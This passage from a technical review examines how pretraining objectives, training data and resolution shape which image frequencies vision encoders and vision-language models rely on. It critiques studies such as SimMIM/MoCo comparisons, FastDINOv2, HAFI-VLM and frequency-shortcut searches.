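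Park and colleagues also added noise to the pixels, in bands each covering a tenth of the frequency range, and measured the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the frozen models. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy considerably more than MoCo's, again according to curves without listed values. Fine noise therefore disturbs SimMIM's features more, but this doesn't show that SimMIM recognises objects from fine detail. SimMIM's classifier was also less accurate before noise was added, so it may have had less margin for error.

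Fine-tuning each entire network with labels narrowed the gap in noise sensitivity and moved SimMIM's later layers towards lower token-grid frequencies. By contrast, *HAFI-VLM* reports that the share of energy in each token-grid band hardly changed after fine-tuning a vision encoder on questions about text in photographs. SimMIM may have needed to change more, since reconstructing patches is a less direct preparation for classification than matching images to captions.

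The frequencies a network keeps depend on where it makes its predictions as well as on the objective. SimMIM has only a small prediction head, and its last four layers reduced high token-grid frequencies. Park and colleagues suggest that these layers work as a decoder, turning features back into pixels. MAE, another masked method, has a separate decoder. Its encoder kept the high frequencies until the final layer, while its decoder favoured low frequencies and predicted blurred images.

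Park and colleagues equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture. They support this with results on Stylized ImageNet, where, compared with a supervised ViT, MoCo relied more on shape and SimMIM relied more on texture. But masked training doesn't always produce a texture-based model. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), MAE and CLIP models did significantly better than DINOv2 on a test of sensitivity to an image's global structure. MAE did so with a training set about the size of ImageNet, far smaller than DINOv2's 142 million images.

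The two objectives can also work together. Park and colleagues trained hybrid models on the loss $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{masked}}+\lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the early layers amplified high token-grid frequencies and the late layers reduced them. The hybrid did better than either method alone at classifying species in iNaturalist 2018 and labelling the pixels of scenes in ADE20K:

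| Weight $\lambda$ on the contrastive loss | iNaturalist 2018 accuracy | ADE20K score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimMIM) | 62.1% | 35.4 |
| 0.2 (hybrid) | 68.8% | 42.2 |
| 1 (MoCo) | 66.2% | 39.7 |

The ADE20K column fits poorly with the frequency explanation. MoCo beats SimMIM by 4.3 points, although Park and colleagues argue that contrastive models are unsuited to labelling pixels because their tokens are too similar. The hybrid was pretrained for only 100 epochs, and if the other two models were too, SimMIM may not have had time to catch up.

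### Refitting a classifier on filtered images

Testing how well a classifier does with fine image detail alone is another way to compare pretraining objectives. An appendix to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* reports such a test on four frozen encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained mainly on images alone.

The experimenters filtered the images in the Fourier domain, trained a linear probe on 16 filtered images per class, and tested it on other images filtered the same way. They averaged the results over 11 datasets, which include everyday objects, pets, aircraft, textures and satellite photographs. The high-pass filter kept only frequencies of 32 cycles per image and above.

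| Encoder | Accuracy on high-pass images | Share of clean accuracy kept | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% | about 86% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% | about 83% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% | about 83% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% | about 75% |

The last column is the first divided by the second. These results are strong for such a severe filter, because frequencies from 32 to 112 cycles per image carry only about 10% of a photograph's contrast, given the exponent of 2.46 reported for ImageNet. These frequencies are also far above the token grid's limit of 7 or 8 cycles per image, so the channels of individual tokens must hold much of this detail.

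Refitting the probe makes this a more direct test of the features than running filtered images through a fixed classifier. Suppose the filter shifts every image's feature vector by the same amount in the same direction. The classes remain just as far apart, but the boundaries of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs are now in the wrong place, so it may fail completely. A refitted probe would be as accurate as it was on unfiltered images. Bai and colleagues used fixed classifiers, so ViT-B's poor high-pass accuracy could have come from the features, the classifier or both.

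Refitting the probe doesn't solve every problem, because the frozen encoder still processes images unlike those it was trained on. With only 16 examples per class, the probe may also miss a useful pattern that it would find with more training data. Like other high-pass tests, this one measures whether the high band is sufficient, not whether the encoder needs it.

The appendix also describes a low-pass version of the test but gives no results for it, so it is hard to tell whether the DINO models are especially good with fine detail or just better at coping with filtered images in general. DINOv2 and SigLIP have almost the same implied clean accuracy, yet DINOv2 is 4.8 points ahead on high-pass images, so overall accuracy is unlikely to explain that gap.

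This seems to conflict with the finding that contrastive training produces smooth feature maps, since Park and colleagues measured similar attention patterns in DINO and MoCo. But smooth feature maps can still carry fine image detail, and DINOv2 adds masked prediction to DINO's objective.

### Objective, data and model size

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* concludes that encoders trained with captions carry less of the fine detail that distinguishes similar classes. It offers this as one possible explanation for why DINOv3 did better than SigLIP on aircraft and satellite images. Kitessa and Zhao similarly suggest that language alignment and self-distillation put different pressures on a model. But the four encoders differ in more than their objectives:

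| Factor | Held fixed in the filter-and-probe test? |
|---|---|
| Resolution of the test images | Yes, 224 × 224 pixels |
| Labelled examples per class | Yes, 16 |
| Model size | Probably, since the clean accuracies fit the "Base" models |
| Patch size | No, 14 pixels for DINOv2 and 16 for the others |
| Pretraining data | No |
| Pretraining augmentations and length | No |

Patch size can't explain DINOv3's lead, because CLIP and SigLIP use patches of the same size. The training data are a more serious confound. DINOv2's pretraining set was assembled by searching the web for images similar to those in selected datasets, which included the training images of 9 of the 11 benchmarks. Near-copies of the test images were removed, but DINOv2 still trained on many images of similar subjects. An encoder trained on many photographs of aircraft may learn the small details that distinguish one aircraft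 from another, whatever its objective. DINOv3's data came from a similar search, but the list of starting datasets hasn't been published.

Accuracy on high-pass images also varies as much within each type of training as between types. SigLIP beats CLIP by 8.0 points, though both learn to match images with captions and their losses differ only slightly. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 6.6 points, while DINOv2 and SigLIP differ by only 4.8. Something other than the broad type of objective must therefore have a large effect, most likely the data or the length of training.

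A better comparison would train both objectives on the same images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, did this with CLIP and DINO. Both models were ViT-B/16s that trained from scratch for 20 epochs on the same 10 million web images at 224 pixels. CLIP also received the captions. They then fitted linear probes on several datasets of unfiltered images:

| Dataset | CLIP | DINO |
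|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

CLIP led DINO by 20.6 points on cars and 9.3 on birds, which suggests that training on captions doesn't make an encoder worse at fine distinctions in general. Captions often name a car's model or a bird's species, so the network may learn from them which details matter. DINO may also need more than 20 epochs to learn those details.

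Liu and colleagues also found a difference in visual detail when they collected pairs of images that either CLIP or DINO, but not both, rated as very similar. CLIP tended to match images with the same kind of object or the same printed text, whereas DINO tended to match colours and styles. Colour and style can both lie at low image frequencies, so this doesn't show that DINO favours high ones.

They didn't filter any images by frequency, but their two models would be ideal for the filter-and-probe test. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* had a similar opportunity. It includes an encoder called Web-SSL, trained with the DINO method on the images used for MetaCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP. The paper reports its accuracy on ordinary images but gives no result for filtered ones. (The version it used was also larger than its MetaCLIP model.)

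Augmentation is another possible cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that removing low frequencies sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy, and suggests that the captions and the lack of complex augmentations in CLIP's training may both be responsible.

### Training on low-resolution images first

In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the DINOv2 objective but changed the training images. For the first 75% of training, they shrank the large crops from 224 to 112 pixels and the small ones from 96 to 48. They then restarted the optimiser and trained on full-size crops for the remaining 25%. In this stage they also added random noise to one square region of each image, a technique called Gaussian noise patching.

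Shrinking a crop to 112 pixels removes image frequencies above 56 cycles along each axis. It also cuts the number of patches from 196 to 49, which makes training much cheaper. With a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, training took 10.3 days, compared with 16.6 for ordinary DINOv2, on the same type of graphics processor. Memory use in the first stage fell from 33.5 to 9.5 gigabytes per processor. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. (The paper gives the length of the baseline's training as 250 epochs in one place and 200 in another. If it was 250, part of the time saved came from training for fewer epochs.)

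Most of the other experiments used a smaller ViT-S/16 and ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes and 50,000 training images. In this setup, the low-resolution stage didn't speed up early learning. FastDINOv2 took 5.3 hours to reach 65% accuracy, while the baseline took 4.8. The benefit came after the switch to full resolution, and FastDINOv2 reached 78% in 13.1 hours, compared with 23.0 for the baseline.

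Over 200 epochs, accuracy was 78.1% with the 75/25 split, compared with 73.9% for full-size images throughout and 69.7% for low-resolution images throughout. Starting with low-resolution images therefore helped, but the model still needed to train on full-size images afterward.

To measure robustness, Zhang and colleagues used validation images with 19 kinds of corruption, grouped by the frequencies they mainly affect. The averages below come from their results for individual corruptions. All three models have nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

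| Corruption group | DINOv2 | Low resolution first | Low resolution first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency (brightness, contrast, fog, frost) | 53.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| Middle-frequency (mostly blur) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| High-frequency (four kinds of pixel noise) | 32.8% | 30.9% | 57.3% |
| Mixed (such as JPEG compression) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| All 19 corruptions | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

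Starting at low resolution made the model slightly more resistant to low-frequency corruptions and slightly less resistant to high-frequency ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards high-frequency features, though the caption to their results table describes the opposite bias. The changes average less than 2 points, so repeated training runs are needed to confirm them. The noise patches had a much larger effect. The four kinds of pixel noise account for about 85% of the full method's gain, which is unsurprising because the model trained on noisy patches.

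The improvement didn't carry over to the larger experiment. With ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet, the average error on corrupted images was 56.7% for FastDINOv2 and 56.5% for DINOv2. FastDINOv2 therefore roughly matched DINOv2's robustness with less compute.

Zhang and colleagues also made a Fourier heat map for the ImageNet-100 model, using five validation images per class. The model had lower error than DINOv2 at the highest frequencies and, most clearly, in the low-to-middle range, but higher error between the middle and high ranges. They made the heat map only for the complete method, so it can't separate the effect of low-resolution training from that of the noise patches.

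This experiment can separate causes that are mixed together in finished models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues changed the training procedure but kept the objective, architecture and source images the same. The large rise in noise resistance must therefore come from the new procedure, so the objective alone doesn't determine which frequencies disturb a model.

The smaller effects are harder to attribute to frequency itself, because shrinking an image also changes its scale and the number of tokens. A pattern at 28 cycles per image repeats twice across each 16-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, but four times in a 112-pixel one. The patch embedding therefore still learns from patterns that are fine relative to its patches, even though the finest detail in the photograph is gone. Applying a low-pass filter at a constant image size would separate the loss of high frequencies from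 these other changes.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on SimCLR with a ResNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 31.0% to 38.7%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, so the gain in robustness doesn't depend on self-distillation or on a transformer. But these tests measure resistance to corruption, not whether the models became better at using fine detail. Fitting new probes on high-pass images before and after the change in training would test that directly.

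## Filtering the input of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, usually with a vision transformer as their first stage. In the typical design that *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, this encoder turns the image into patch tokens, and a connector, or projector, converts them into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the question. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a connector in LLaVA that keeps a vector for every patch and one in Qwen2.5-VL that merges every four neighbouring patches into one. The encoder normally receives no text, so it produces the same tokens for an image whatever the question is.

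Different questions about an image can require very different frequencies. Suppose a 336-pixel photo of a street includes a sign whose letters have strokes and gaps 2 pixels wide. The strokes repeat every 4 pixels, which is 84 cycles per image. Deciding whether the photo was taken outdoors might require fewer than 10 cycles per image. A filter that removes high frequencies could therefore make the sign unreadable without affecting the answer to the outdoor question, so a result for one set of questions may not hold for another.

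### The cutoff at which an answer flips

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested whether a vision-language model relies mainly on low image frequencies or needs both low and high ones. The model was Qwen3-VL-2B, and the test used 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. (The paper also covers larger Qwen3-VL models, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3, but mostly with changes such as rotation and added text.)

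The experimenters filtered each image with circular low-pass and high-pass masks, using a cutoff $c$ between 0 and 1, and recorded the smallest cutoff at which the model's answer changed. Answers changed at smaller cutoffs with low-pass filtering than with high-pass filtering, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to the loss of high frequencies.

That interpretation reverses the direction of the sweep. In a low-pass test, a smaller cutoff filters out more of the image, so an answer that changes only at small cutoffs tolerates the loss of most fine detail. The interpretation would be right if $c$ were the fraction of the frequency range removed, but the paper defines it as the boundary below which frequencies are kept.

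Defining the threshold as the smallest cutoff that changes the answer adds another problem, because it can give the same threshold to answers that need different amounts of detail. Suppose the cutoffs run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. One answer changes only at 0.1, while another needs very fine detail and changes at every cutoff up to 0.8. Both have a threshold of 0.1. Using the largest cutoff that changes the answer would distinguish them, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8.

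For the high-pass test, the smallest cutoff is the right one to record, because filtering gets heavier as $c$ rises. The paper concludes from this test that low-frequency content alone is insufficient, but high-pass images contain no low frequencies, so they can't test this. Failures on them show that the remaining high frequencies were insufficient. The two sweeps therefore don't rule out a model that relies mainly on low frequencies.

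The experiment also tracked the model's confidence as the filter changed. It scored every answer option by its log-probability $s$ and defined the margin as

$$\text{margin}(x)=s(o^*\mid x)-\max_{o\neq o^*}s(o\mid x)$$

where $o^*$ is the chosen option for image $x$. If the model gives option A a probability of 60% and its closest rival 30%, the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69. If filtering changes these to 45% and 40%, the margin drops to 0.12 but the answer is still A. The margin can therefore reveal an effect that the answer hides. To follow the original answer through a sweep, the experimenters subtracted the score of its strongest rival, so the value becomes negative once the answer flips.

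In the two examples shown, the margin declined well before the answer changed. The paper takes this gradual decline as evidence that the model needs several bands together, but a model that relied on one wide band would also show a gradual decline as the filter removed more of that band. The cutoff where the decline begins would be more informative. Two images are also too few to establish a pattern.

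Whether an answer flips also depends on the model's initial confidence. An answer with a small margin may change after almost any disturbance, whichever frequency band the filter removes. A flip can also correct a wrong answer. In one experiment, shifting images sideways by up to 16 pixels made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. Removing detail can also help. In *SemVink* (2025), shrinking optical illusions let models recognise hidden content they had missed at full resolution.

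The noise experiment in *Same Answer, Different Representations* is better evidence that high frequencies matter. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise each changed about half of the model's answers. That rate is surprisingly high, since rotating the image by 30 degrees changed only 12%. In a supplementary test of the same model on 100 images from another benchmark, Gaussian noise changed 2.9% of answers and blur changed 8.0%. The paper cautions that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Repeating the first experiment with the noise set to zero would show whether the procedure itself changed some of the answers.

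### Equal pixel error in every band

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) weakened one band of image frequencies or added noise to it, then tested classification on ten easy ImageNet categories. Filtering or noise can change the pixels by very different amounts in different bands, so they adjusted the strength of each change until the pixel error was the same in every band.

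They had first measured each model's contrast sensitivity. They showed the models patterns of band-limited noise at increasing contrast and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The threshold was the contrast that produced a "yes" half the time, and sensitivity was one divided by that threshold. They present detailed results for two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. In both, changes to the bands with the highest sensitivity reduced classification accuracy the most.

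Matching the pixel error makes the test fairer because each change to the image is the same size, but less fair because it removes a larger share of some bands than of others. With the exponent of 2.46 reported for ImageNet, the octave from 1 to 2 cycles per image has about 31% of a photograph's contrast, and the octave from 56 to 112 has about 5%. Removing 4% of the total takes away roughly an eighth of the low octave but more than four fifths of the high one. The test therefore compares the harm done by equal changes to the pixels, not how much the model depends on each complete band.

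The sensitivity measurements depended on language as well as vision. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried 25 wordings of the question on each model and found that small changes in wording could change the answers to the same images. The InternVL2.5 models were especially unstable, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more consistent. The curve they fitted to the answers also assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image, so a general tendency to answer "yes" could be mistaken for high sensitivity.

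### A stable energy profile in the encoder

*HAFI-VLM* looks inside the encoder for a reason why these models struggle with details such as small print. Its diagnosis concerns token-grid frequency. At each layer $\ell$, it divides the power of the feature maps into low, middle and high bands and calculates each band's share:

$$\rho_\ell^b=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega_b}\bar P_\ell(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v}\bar P_\ell(u,v)}$$

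$\bar P_\ell$ is the power averaged over all channels, and $\Omega_b$ is the set of token-grid frequencies in band $b$. These profiles differed between CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised transformer but hardly changed with the images or after fine-tuning. The paper calls this stability "spectral response rigidity". The fine-tuning, on TextVQA's questions about text in photographs, updated all of the encoder's weights, so a frozen encoder can't explain the stability.

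The content of the representations can change while their frequency profile stays the same. Power leaves out phase, so a channel could switch from marking the left half of the image to marking the right half without altering the profile. Averaging over channels hides further changes. Training on TextVQA could turn a channel that detects fur into one that detects lettering without changing the profile, if the new feature formed patches of a similar size.

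The formula may also make the profile look more stable than it is, because the total in the denominator includes the DC component. If the mean over all tokens accounts for 90% of the power, the high band's share could double from 1% to 2%, a rise of only one percentage point.

*HAFI-VLM* argues that the encoder needs to extract different frequencies for different questions, because it otherwise produces the same tokens for a question about small print and one about the whole scene. But identical tokens are a problem only if they lack information that one of the questions requires. An encoder could provide the information for both questions and let the language model select from it. The token-grid profile can't show whether information is missing, since the shapes of small letters may be stored in the channels of individual tokens.

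### Letting the question choose the frequencies

The proposed remedy cuts the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform to each one. It orders each block's 64 coefficients from low to high frequency and splits them into three groups: 16 low, 24 middle and 24 high. A separate branch turns each group into its own set of tokens.

These groups cover very different frequencies from the bands in the diagnosis. In a 336-pixel image, each step in a block's cosine frequency adds 21 cycles per image, so even the "low" group includes waves above 80 cycles. The token grid of LLaVA's encoder is 24 patches wide, so its maximum frequency is 12 cycles per image. The branch therefore provides fine pixel detail, but the token-grid measurements don't show that this detail is missing.

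At three depths in the encoder, the patch tokens retrieve information from the new tokens through attention, with a preference for nearby parts of the image. The update is

$$V_i=V_i^-+\lambda_i\sum_b g_i^b\,\Delta V_i^b$$

$V_i^-$ contains the patch tokens before the update at layer $i$, $\Delta V_i^b$ is the information retrieved from band $b$, and $\lambda_i$ limits the total change. The weights $g_i^b$ sum to one across the three bands. A small network sets them from the question and the current image features, so the model can draw on different bands for different questions about the same photograph. Another component, the VEL-Adapter, adjusts the attention in the first four layers of the language model to suit the altered tokens.

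After training, middle and high frequencies received more weight for questions about attributes and categories, and low and middle frequencies for questions about objects and relations. The table gives benchmark scores for two models. The fine-tuned versions were trained with the same settings but without a frequency branch.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | LLaVA-1.5 with HAFI | Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-VL with HAFI |
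|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 64.3 | 68.5 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 24.9 | 31.4 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 18.9 | 24.6 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 79.3 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 64.3 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 86.6 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 87.9 |

LLaVA gains an average of 4.9 points across the paper's eight benchmarks, and Qwen gains 1.9. The fine-tuned versions are the right comparison, because ordinary fine-tuning had already raised LLaVA's TextVQA score from 58.2 to 64.3. The gains extend beyond reading small print. LLaVA improved most on MMBench, and Qwen improved more on VQAv2 than on TextVQA or DocVQA, although its DocVQA score had little room to rise.

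Adapting to the question accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Removing the text conditioning from the LLaVA version lowered its scores on four benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The model kept most of its advantage over the fine-tuned model on VQAv2, TextVQA and ChartQA, but lost nearly all of it on POPE.

Removing the VEL-Adapter lowered scores more. Based on the scores in the paper, TextVQA fell by 9.6 points, ChartQA by 7.4, VQAv2 by 6.5 and POPE by 3.1. The paper lists the differences for TextVQA and POPE as 9.3 and 7.9, which inflates its average loss from about 6.7 points to 7.8. Without the adapter, the model did worse on all four benchmarks than the fine-tuned model with no frequency branch, so the extra image information was of little use until the language model had adjusted to it. A version that injected ordinary pixel patches instead of sorted frequencies would show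 whether the frequency bands themselves help.

### Encoder, connector or language model

A model may give a wrong answer on a filtered image because the encoder doesn't represent the remaining content, the connector loses it, or the language model fails to use it. *Same Answer, Different Representations* compares hidden states from the last layer of the language model, after all three stages, and acknowledges that these states can't show where a change began.

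Its tests with added text show how much the language model can affect the answers. Writing a message such as "Answer is B" on the image changed 19.2% of answers, while random characters of similar length and ink density changed 6.4%. Both kinds of text should have similar image frequencies, so most of the difference must come from what the message means. The language model's default answers matter too. When asked whether an object was present in a blank image, the same model nearly always answered "no", so it could keep answering "no" correctly however much a filter removed.

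Changing the question while keeping the image fixed can isolate the language model's contribution. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used 1,200 images, each combining the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. With a neutral prompt, LLaVA-NeXT 7B chose the low-frequency object in 52.4% of the cases where it named either one. An automated search found prompts that lowered this figure to 48.7% or raised it to 54.5%. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the range was 32.9% to 38.6%. In both models the encoder produced the same tokens for every prompt, so the shift must have arisen after the encoder. The shift was small, but it means that a measured frequency preference depends partly on the prompt and the language model.

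Another approach is to test whether the answer can be recovered at each stage of the model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on features from the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compared the probes' results with the model's final answers. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) applied the same idea to a test in which models had to transcribe the contents of a grid. Probes recovered much more of the grid from the encoder alone than appeared in the complete models' answers. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) cites similar findings for other visual tasks, where the model contained the necessary information but its written answer was wrong.

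Probes are trained on the exact task and the complete model is not, so a gap between the probe's results and the model's answers may reflect this missing training as well as a loss of information. Later stages can also improve the features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model refines the visual information it receives, so a feature may be easier to read in the language model than at the encoder's output.

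A filter may remove detail from the encoder's output without changing the model's final answer, because the language model may compensate for the loss. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled parts of self-attention in three models with CLIP encoders and found that the language model could largely make up for visual tokens that carried less context. Probes fitted to the encoder's tokens for filtered images could test the encoder separately, and their accuracy could be compared with that of the complete model on the same questions. None of these frequency studies combines the two measurements.

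## How the training data decide which band a model uses

Most of the experiments so far used networks trained on photographs of everyday objects. A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, so the same architecture could use a different band if trained on different images. In this section, frequency means image frequency unless stated otherwise.

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that predicts a class in the training data and that the model uses instead of the object itself. If zebras are the only striped things in a dataset, a network can label them from the frequencies of the stripes and never learn the shape of the animal. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, show a network labelling a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with high confidence. (This is a different Wang from the one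 behind the smoothing theorem.)

### Classes built from known bands

To control which frequencies were informative, Wang and colleagues generated 32-pixel images by adding up random waves. They divided the spectrum into four bands of equal width and made four datasets, each with a different band $b$ singled out:

| Class | Bands in its images | Extra pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All except $b$ | Yes |
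| 1 | All except $b$ | No |
| 2 | All four | No |
| 3 | Only $b$ | No |

The extra pattern consists of diagonal waves that appear in no other class. A ResNet18 generally learned class 3 first in all four datasets, even when $b$ was the highest band. It therefore learned the most distinctive frequencies first, and these weren't always the low ones. *Frequency Analysis of Neural Network*, a poster on the same experiment, reports this for AlexNet, an older CNN. The experiment did not test any transformers.

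This is compatible with the well-known finding that neural networks learn low frequencies first. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that the finding concerns a third kind of frequency, which describes how abruptly a network's output changes as its input changes. A network can learn a smooth rule first and still base that rule on fine stripes.

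For image frequencies, they cite an equation by Pinson and colleagues for how a convolution filter learns. In simplified notation, it is

$$\frac{d|\hat r_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|\hat r_j|^2\,|\hat\phi_j|\,(s-a)$$

Here $\hat r_j$ is the filter's response to frequency $j$, $\hat\phi_j$ is the amplitude of that frequency in a pattern that distinguishes the classes, $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data, $a$ is the amount the network has already learned, and $c$ is a constant. Growth is exponential, so small differences in the data become large ones in the filter. If one frequency has twice the amplitude of another, its power in the filter grows a hundredfold in the time the other's grows tenfold. Networks will often learn low frequencies first because those usually dominate in photographs. The equation doesn't cover self-attention.

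Wang and colleagues also removed two of the four bands from the test images. In the two networks they highlight, accuracy on class 2 changed by only a point, although all four bands defined the class. They call this a shortcut, but two bands are enough for a correct rule, because an image that contains $b$ and any other band can only belong to class 2. The rule causes errors only on new images where such a combination can belong to another class.

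### Class-specific frequencies in photographs

The same group then studied ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On average, zebra photographs had more middle- and high-frequency content than the other classes, while hummingbird photographs had less energy across almost the whole spectrum. A ResNet18 learned both classes early.

One study removed one frequency at a time from each class's images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. It kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for the class, then filtered every test image, whatever its class, to leave only those. If the network recognised the class from these frequencies and also gave its label to many images from other classes, those frequencies counted as a shortcut.

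| Model | Class whose frequencies they kept | Images of that class labelled correctly | Other images given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet50 | Zebra | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
| ResNet18, stylised training images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet18, stylised training images | Container ship | 6% | 6% |
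| ViT-B | Siamese cat | 82% | 22% |
| ViT-B | Container ship | 92% | 25% |

Replacing the textures in the training images moved the ResNet18's strongest shortcut to the Siamese cat class. Augmentation can therefore change a model's shortcuts without removing its tendency to use them.

The ViT-B rows use the frequencies selected for the ResNet18 trained on stylised images. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts transfer between architectures. The Siamese cat results support this, but the container ship results don't, because the ResNet18 recognised only 6% of the ships from those frequencies and so had no shortcut to transfer. The experiment shows that ViT-B can recognise some classes from very few frequencies, but it didn't include a search for the frequencies that ViT-B relied on most.

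The group also tested the CNNs on cartoons, sketches, toys and other renditions of related objects. The correct answer for a horse, for example, was "zebra". The networks gave that answer at most 6% of the time, far below their averages of 37% to 49% across all ten classes. This is weak evidence that they had ignored the zebra's shape, because "ox" was also among the possible answers and isn't an obviously worse label for a horse. The paper also reports above-average results for tabby cats, the stand-in for Siamese cats, and explains them by a shortcut that still works, but its table shows only one of the six networks above average on tabby cats.

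### Shortcuts in ImageNet-scale transformers

Removing frequencies one at a time can miss a group that matters only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) replaced this method with a random search. The search divides the spectrum into 16 large blocks, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the network's loss on each class. The best selections go on to the next round, with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain. On ImageNet-10, ResNet18 recognised 88% of airliners from a set found this way, compared with 8% from the older method's set, so the 2023 results had missed some strong shortcuts.

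The search takes about nine days per model on the full ImageNet, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older method. The group ran it on two ResNets, a ViT-B, and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes each model recognised from the selected 5% of frequencies.

| Model | More than 10% of images correct | More than 50% correct | More than 90% correct |
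|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts are rare in all four models, and the transformers have more of the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the CCT result as showing the strongest tendency towards shortcut learning. It could also mean that CCT is better at classifying corrupted images in general. CCT and ResNet50 have almost the same accuracy on clean photographs (80.6% and 80.1%), but CCT scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, and ResNet50 scored 48.9%. The models were also public checkpoints trained with different recipes, so the table can't isolate the effect of architecture.

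The models did better on shortcut classes than on other classes in three tests whose images differed from the training images: newly collected photographs, corrupted images and adversarial examples. On sketches, they did about equally well on both groups, and on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys, they did worse on the shortcut classes. The paper's explanation is that most of the shortcuts are textures, which survive corruption but not a change of artistic medium.

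That explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares different classes within the same network. A class with a distinctive texture may simply be easy to recognise in photographs and hard to recognise in cartoons. Showing that the shortcut is responsible would require training a network without it and testing the same classes.

### Tissue, fabric and ground surfaces

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (June 2026) examines tasks in which an object's outline is little help. Its main datasets contain colorectal tissue scans (14 classes), fabrics (27 classes), ground surfaces (40 classes), and a mix of real and AI-generated pictures, with CIFAR-10 included for contrast. The models are two CNNs (ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3) and two transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny), all trained from scratch.

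The experimenters applied the cosine transform to every training and test image and removed the lowest frequencies in diagonal strips, starting from the corner that holds the DC component. They retrained the network at each step. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose on all four texture datasets, by as much as 10%, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. Removing the highest frequencies made little difference.

The appendix gives exact values for two of the datasets. Those below use the study's standard training settings.

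| Dataset | Model | Original images | First diagonal removed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground surfaces | ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 76.6% | 77.3% (4 diagonals) |
| Ground surfaces | ViT-Small | 64.4% | 71.8% | 73.3% (4 diagonals) |
| Tissue scans | ViT-Small | 80.3% | 84.2% | 84.9% (6 diagonals) |

Removing the first diagonal accounts for 83% to 91% of the improvement in each row. That diagonal contains only the DC coefficient for each colour channel, so removing it only subtracts the image's average colour. The "low-frequency shortcut" in these results is therefore mostly a reliance on overall colour and brightness. This fits the paper's suggestion that the networks were learning from shading and camera effects, but it is a much narrower finding than a preference for coarse structure.

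Across the tissue, fabric and ground datasets, removing low frequencies helped in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It helped every CNN and transformer on tissue and ground, but only the CNNs on fabrics. The paper attributes this difference to a stronger low-frequency bias in transformers and to the backgrounds and body shapes in the fabric photographs, which show people wearing the clothes. But the paper used different training recipes for the CNNs and transformers. The transformers were also sensitive to their settings, and ViT-Small's accuracy on unfiltered ground images ranged from 35% to 64% across six settings.

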